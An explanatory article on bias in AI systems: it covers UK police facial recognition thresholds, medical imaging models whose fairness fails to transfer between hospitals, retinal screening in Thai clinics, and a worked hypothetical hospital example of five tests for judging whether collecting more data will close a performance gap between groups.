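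The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It therefore could not question the lower threshold when police chiefs restored it.

### A replacement with a safe range

Newer software may itself be less biased. The police were using a version from 2020, and Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In NIST's tests, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Cognitec changed its algorithms over the years, so the improvement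 can't be credited to better training data alone.

The Home Office has chosen software from another company, Idemia, as the replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers. This software uses a different scale, on which wrong people scored at most 3,051 and the right person scored at least 3,981. Because the two ranges did not overlap, any threshold between them produced no errors for any group.

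Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,212, the false positive rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The testers did not find this difference statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women and 82 white women, so it could easily have missed a real difference of that size. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black subjects who were in the database.

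The safe range may also be narrower in practice, or may not exist. Poor pictures would lower the right person's score, and a database of 19 million photographs would give wrong people more chances to score highly. If the scores of right and wrong people overlap, police will again have to choose between missing more suspects and accepting more false matches, and forces that want more leads will again have a reason to lower the threshold.

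A minister had said that police could use new facial recognition software at settings with no statistically significant bias. In a letter to the Home Secretary on 19 March 2026, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would be restricted to those settings. The committee also cited allegations that facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including one after the test results came out.

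On 4 November, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces will be able to roll out the new software from 2027. The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement does not specify which thresholds forces may use. Later that month, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge. If a rule requires a test but leaves the threshold to each force, what happened in 2024 could happen again.

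### Fairness at a new hospital

A medical model can also pass a fairness test at one hospital and fail it at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained thousands of models to detect conditions such as a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested the models on five other X-ray collections.

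Many of the models used methods designed to narrow gaps between groups. Some gave more weight to groups with few images or poor results. Others trained the model to remove information about age, race or sex from its representations. These methods could nearly close the gaps on new patients from the Boston hospital without much loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to the other collections. Models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere, although higher accuracy did tend to carry over.

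Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in error for group B − change in error for group A)

Suppose a model misses 12% of cases in both groups at one hospital. At a second hospital, group B's patients are more often too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine that produces poorer images. If the model's miss rate there is 3 points higher for group A and 9 points higher for group B, a 6-point gap opens between the groups. Balanced data from the first hospital would not have prevented this if few of its patients had portable X-rays.

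Yang and colleagues found that the models whose representations encoded the least information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites. Developers could use this finding to choose between models when they have no data from the new hospital. But it is only a tendency, and it can't replace a test on local patients.

Larger and more general models have not removed the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and their written reports instead of from labels for each disease. On five datasets from different parts of the world, the models underdiagnosed women and Black patients compared with radiologists, and underdiagnosed Black women even more often.

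### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Sometimes a model is accurate for local patients but the clinic can't use it as intended. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a model that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the graders detected 74%. These results gave no obvious sign that poor coverage of Thai patients was a problem.

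Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics that used the model, for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses took the photographs, and only two clinics had a dedicated screening room that could be made dark enough. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

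Under the original study rules, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, even if a nurse saw no sign of disease. For some, this meant a long journey to a hospital and time off work. Some nurses expected the trip to be an unnecessary hardship, so they discouraged patients from taking part.

The clinics also had to upload each photograph over the internet. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours during a screening session, and staff screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

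These failures affected patients differently depending on where they lived and how easily they could travel. Beede and colleagues did not measure error rates by age, sex or income, so the study doesn't show how large the resulting gaps were. A standard accuracy test would miss most of the problem, because it leaves out patients whose photographs the system rejects and those who never get screened.

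The researchers changed the study rules so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This could spare some patients a trip without changing the model.

### What local data can repair

Some of these failures happened because the systems needed data from the places that use them. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures. To do that well, they need realistic pictures of people whose identities they know, with enough people from each group to measure both kinds of error. Testing on these pictures could identify a threshold with small gaps between groups, if one exists, but police would still have to accept losing leads by using it.

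Developers can use images from a new hospital to find a gap and often to narrow it. They can recalibrate the model's scores or fine-tune the model on images from the hospital's machines. Daneshjou and colleagues closed a gap between skin tones by fine-tuning on photographs from Stanford's clinics. The labels must be accurate, and collecting enough cases from a small group may take a long time. A hospital needs about 140 ill patients from a group to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points.

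In Thailand, developers could train the model on photographs from dim rooms so that it rejects fewer of them. This would help only if a photograph still shows whether the retina is damaged. If it doesn't, the system should reject it, and the clinic needs curtains or a better camera. More training photographs would not help patients whose clinic loses its connection or who can't afford the trip to a specialist.

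## How can one tell in advance whether more data will help?

Collecting data on more people is slow and expensive, so a developer who finds a gap needs to know beforehand whether more data could close it. The table lists five tests in the order a developer could run them.

| Test | Result that supports collecting more data | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap real? | The gap is clearly larger than its margin of error | It could be chance, so test more people first |
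| Are the labels right? | A better measurement finds similar errors in both groups | One group has more errors, so correct the labels first |
| Does the threshold cause the gap? | The gap remains when both groups have the same rate of false alarms | The gap disappears, so change the threshold |
| Is the group's error still falling? | It falls as the group's training examples increase | It is flat, so record new information or change the model |
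| Does a pilot help? | A small batch of new data lowers the error | It does nothing or harm, so look for another source |

The order matters because the later tests rely on the earlier ones. For example, a model's error measured against biased labels can fall steadily while its predictions get further from the true values.

A hypothetical example shows how the tests work. A hospital uses a model to flag emergency patients who may have heart failure, so that doctors can arrange a scan. The model was trained on 20,000 patients from group A and 2,000 from group B, with doctors' recorded diagnoses as labels. On the test set, it finds 90% of the patients with heart failure in group A and 80% in group B.

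### Is the gap real?

The share of ill patients that a model finds is its sensitivity. The 95% margin of error for a measured sensitivity s is about

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

where n is the number of ill people in the test set. Healthy people don't count towards n, so a large test set may still contain very few useful cases from a small group. A sensitivity of 0.80 has a margin of about 0.12 if it comes from 40 ill patients, and about 0.025 if it comes from 1,000.

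The hospital tested the model on 1,000 ill patients from group A but only 40 from group B. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 12.5 points, so there may be no gap. The hospital then finds another 360 ill patients from group B in older records that it had not used for training. The model's sensitivity across all 400 group B patients is 78%. The gap is now 12 points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

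A test may find no gap because the group is too small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which its method detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as the inputs the system uses and documented practice. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of fairness audits on synthetic patients, adds that an audit may find nothing because it examined the wrong features. The audit's output looks the same whether there is no gap, the group is too small or the features are wrong.

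*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it has a 1 in 16 chance of rejecting all four members of a group even if it treats them like everyone else. Testing many groups can also turn up differences that aren't real. A developer who compares 20 groups that don't differ should expect about one to look significantly different at the usual 5% level.

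### Are the labels right?

To check its labels, the hospital gives a heart ultrasound to 500 randomly chosen patients from each group. The scans find heart failure in 60 patients in each group. Doctors had failed to record it in 9 of these patients in group A and 11 in group B. Sixty cases per group are too few to reveal a modest bias. But the scans would almost certainly have shown it if doctors had missed 40% of the cases in group B, so the hospital keeps its labels.

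The sample has to be random. Patients who already had an ultrasound got it because a doctor suspected a problem, so they can't show how many cases doctors overlook.

Developers who can't afford new measurements can look for cheaper warning signs. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether the model is worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones in the disadvantaged group. This can be a sign of wrong labels, but it would also happen if the group were harder to predict. Parikh and colleagues find that their check on image outlines becomes less sensitive when the model has learned the annotators' systematic errors. They treat its results as signs of possible bias and note that a small set of clean labels can confirm it directly.

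### Does the threshold cause the gap?

The hospital next tries different thresholds for group B. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100.

| Group and threshold | Ill patients found | Healthy patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 50 | 90% | 15% |
| Group B, 50 | 78% | 12% |
| Group B, 46 | 82% | 15% |
| Group B, 37 | 90% | 25% |

At the same rate of false alarms, the gap is 8 points instead of 12, so the threshold accounts for about a third of it. The rest remains because the model is worse at telling ill and healthy patients apart in group B, and no threshold can change that. The hospital could make the model find 90% of ill patients in both groups, but a quarter of group B's healthy patients would then get an unnecessary scan.

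The hospital also finds that patients in group B are ill more often than patients in group A with the same score. The model underestimates group B's risk, so a lower threshold for that group partly corrects the error. In the diabetes example, by contrast, the corrected model's estimates were accurate, and separate thresholds would have sent the wrong people for screening.

In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, choosing a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores made the scores more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. A developer who recalibrates to narrow a gap in error rates therefore has to check the error rates afterward.

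### Is the group's error still falling?

The hospital now draws a learning curve for group B. It retrains the model with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 patients from group B, keeping all the patients from group A. It repeats this with many random subsamples and averages the results. Each time, it sets the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 15% of healthy patients in group B. The table shows the share of ill patients the model misses, along with two curves that fit the results.

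| Patients from group B | Measured | Curve with a floor of 12% | Curve with a floor of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.6% | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 4,000 | | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 | | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Unlimited | | 12.0% | 6.0% |

The error is still falling, so more patients like these should help. The two curves fit about equally well and predict nearly the same error after the next doubling of the data, but very different error floors. The model misses 10% of ill patients in group A. If the floor for group B is 12%, a small gap will always remain, but if it is 6%, group B's error could fall below group A's current rate. The hospital can use the curves to plan its next batch of data, but not to predict whether the gap will eventually close.

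Other ways of estimating the lowest possible error are also unreliable. When Chen and colleagues tried several on their census data, one gave a range of 10% to 19% for men, while another gave 0.1% to 4%. Variance is easier to estimate. A developer can train several models on different random samples and measure how often their predictions for the same person disagree. If they disagree much more often for one group, that group probably needs more examples.

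If the curve had been flat, the hospital would have needed more information about each patient or a different model. Alloula and colleagues propose that a developer who is only deciding how to divide a fixed number of examples among groups first check how far apart the groups are in the model's representations, instead of training on every possible mix.

### Does a pilot help?

Projecting from a learning curve assumes that new data will resemble the old, and a pilot tests that assumption. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy. They fitted their scaling formula to each genre and used it to estimate which mix of the two would give the lowest error for whichever genre did worse. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews and compared this mix with an equal split and with one that matched the genres' shares of the population.

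Over ten trials, the mix chosen from the pilot gave the lowest average error for the worse-off genre at every training set size, and it didn't raise the overall error. But the recommended mix varied greatly between trials. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for training sets of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for sets of 40,000. A developer relying on a single pilot might therefore collect almost nothing from a genre, or collect mostly that genre. Rolf and colleagues advise caution, especially when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot. Collecting data in stages and refitting the formula after each one would reduce the risk.

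The simulation was also easier than most real projects, because the new reviews came from the same collection as the pilot. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied the harder case of adding data from a different source. Using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. On average, the best added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, the median one raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

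The number of Black patients in the added data, their share of it, and their similarity to the first hospital's Black patients did not predict these changes in accuracy. Accuracy tended to improve when the added data brought the share of a group that the model predicted would have the outcome closer to the share that actually had it. But a developer can see this only by running a pilot that trains the model on some of the new data.

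The range from best to worst probably overstates the real differences between sources, because it compares the extremes of many noisy results. At one hospital, Black patients made up 5% of the total, so a test set of 400 would include only about 20 of them, and one changed prediction would move their accuracy by 5 points. A pilot therefore needs a test set with enough people from the group, or the source that scores best may do so by luck.

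The invented hospital considers getting more records for group B from neighborhood clinics or from a hospital in another city. It gets 1,000 patients' records from each source and adds each batch separately to 1,000 of its own. If the new records are as useful as its own, the share of ill patients missed should fall from 20.6% to about 18%, as on the learning curve. The share falls to 18.3% with the clinics' records but rises to 21.1% with the other hospital's.

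The hospital decides to get 1,000 more records from the clinics and none from the other city. With the pilot batch, that makes 4,000 patients from group B, and the model should then miss about 16% of those who are ill. In the meantime, the hospital lowers the threshold for group B to 46. Even 8,000 patients would probably leave a gap of 4 or 5 points, so it also plans to add a blood test for heart strain to the model's inputs.

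### What unequal performance can and cannot show

These tests start from a performance gap, but such a gap doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the model or its data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model for a given set of inputs will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ in their inputs or outcomes. A larger or more representative dataset doesn't change that.

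Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on age. In both groups, 10% of young people and 40% of old people have it. A model that uses only age makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that everyone is healthy, so it is wrong about 10% of young people and 40% of old people. If group A is 80% young and group B is 40% young, its error rate is 16% for A and 28% for B. Training on more patients would not narrow this 12-point gap.

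Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing groups after adjusting for such differences. In this example, a developer would reweight the whole population to match group B's mix of ages, then compare the model's error on that reweighted population with its error on group B. Both would be 28%, so age explains the gap. In census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance.

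This adjustment can also hide a shortage of data. Suppose the training set has so few old people that the model only guesses for them and is wrong half the time. Group B and the reweighted population now both have an error of 34%. The comparison again shows no difference, although more data on old people would help group B most. The learning curve can distinguish this case from the previous one, because here the error for old people would still be falling as data is added.

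Equal performance can mislead too, because it may depend on who is in the data. Suppose a model finds 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones in both groups. In group A, 80% of cases are severe and everyone who is ill goes to hospital. In group B, only 40% of cases are severe, but many people with mild disease stay at home, so 80% of the cases in hospital are severe. On hospital records, the model's sensitivity is 90% for both groups. If a health service screened everyone with the model, sensitivity would still be 90% for group A but only 80% for group B. Nobody could detect this gap from the hospital records, because the people who stay at home aren't in them.

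### Groups that nobody recorded

A developer can run these tests only on groups labeled in the data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for unlabeled groups. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on 223,228 chest X-rays, holding back about a tenth for testing. Software then sorted the test images into 15 groups by their visual features and the model's predictions. The table compares these groups with ones defined by recorded facts, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

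| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |

Many of the discovered groups differed in how staff took the X-ray or in whether it showed a medical device. One had unusually many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers. A developer who counted only the men and women in the data would not have known to look for this problem.

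The comparison exaggerates the importance of hidden groups because the software used the model's predictions to form them. If it groups together X-rays that the model classifies as positive, sensitivity in that group will be high almost by definition. In the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, the model correctly classified only 2% of the healthy patients. Some groups also remain unexplained. Two with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and developers can't collect more data from a group that nobody can describe. Doctors could still review the X-rays in such groups.

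Many companies don't report results even for the obvious groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-approved medical AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

### What collection costs the people in the data

Targeted data collection falls most heavily on the group that the system already serves worst. Rolf and colleagues warn that it can place an unfair burden of surveillance on a group or bypass people's consent, as IBM did when it used Flickr photographs. Small groups also face a greater privacy risk, because one of ten people in a dataset with a given background and illness is easier to identify than one of ten thousand.

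Developers can collect data with consent, but it takes longer. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, present FHIBE, a collection of images of people for testing computer vision systems for bias. Sony AI paid the participants, and according to its *What is FHIBE?*, all of them gave informed consent and can withdraw it. The team's own account, *FHIBE*, reports that the project took over three years and that following established ethical practices was harder than expected. Training sets usually have to be much larger than test sets like FHIBE, so meeting the same standards would cost more.

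The five tests can help a developer judge whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. In the hospital example, 2,000 clinic patients share their records, and the model finds about 20 more of every 1,000 ill people in group B. Lowering the threshold finds about 40 more without requiring anyone to share records, but it also sends another 30 of every 1,000 healthy people for a scan. If the learning curve had been flat, the clinic patients would have given up some privacy for little or no benefit.

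Who gains from the improvement also matters. The clinic patients may one day need the heart failure model. People who provide photographs for a police face recognition system may get fewer false matches, but they also help build a system that police can use to search for them. Refusing to collect data also harms the group, because its members continue to face errors that more data could have prevented.
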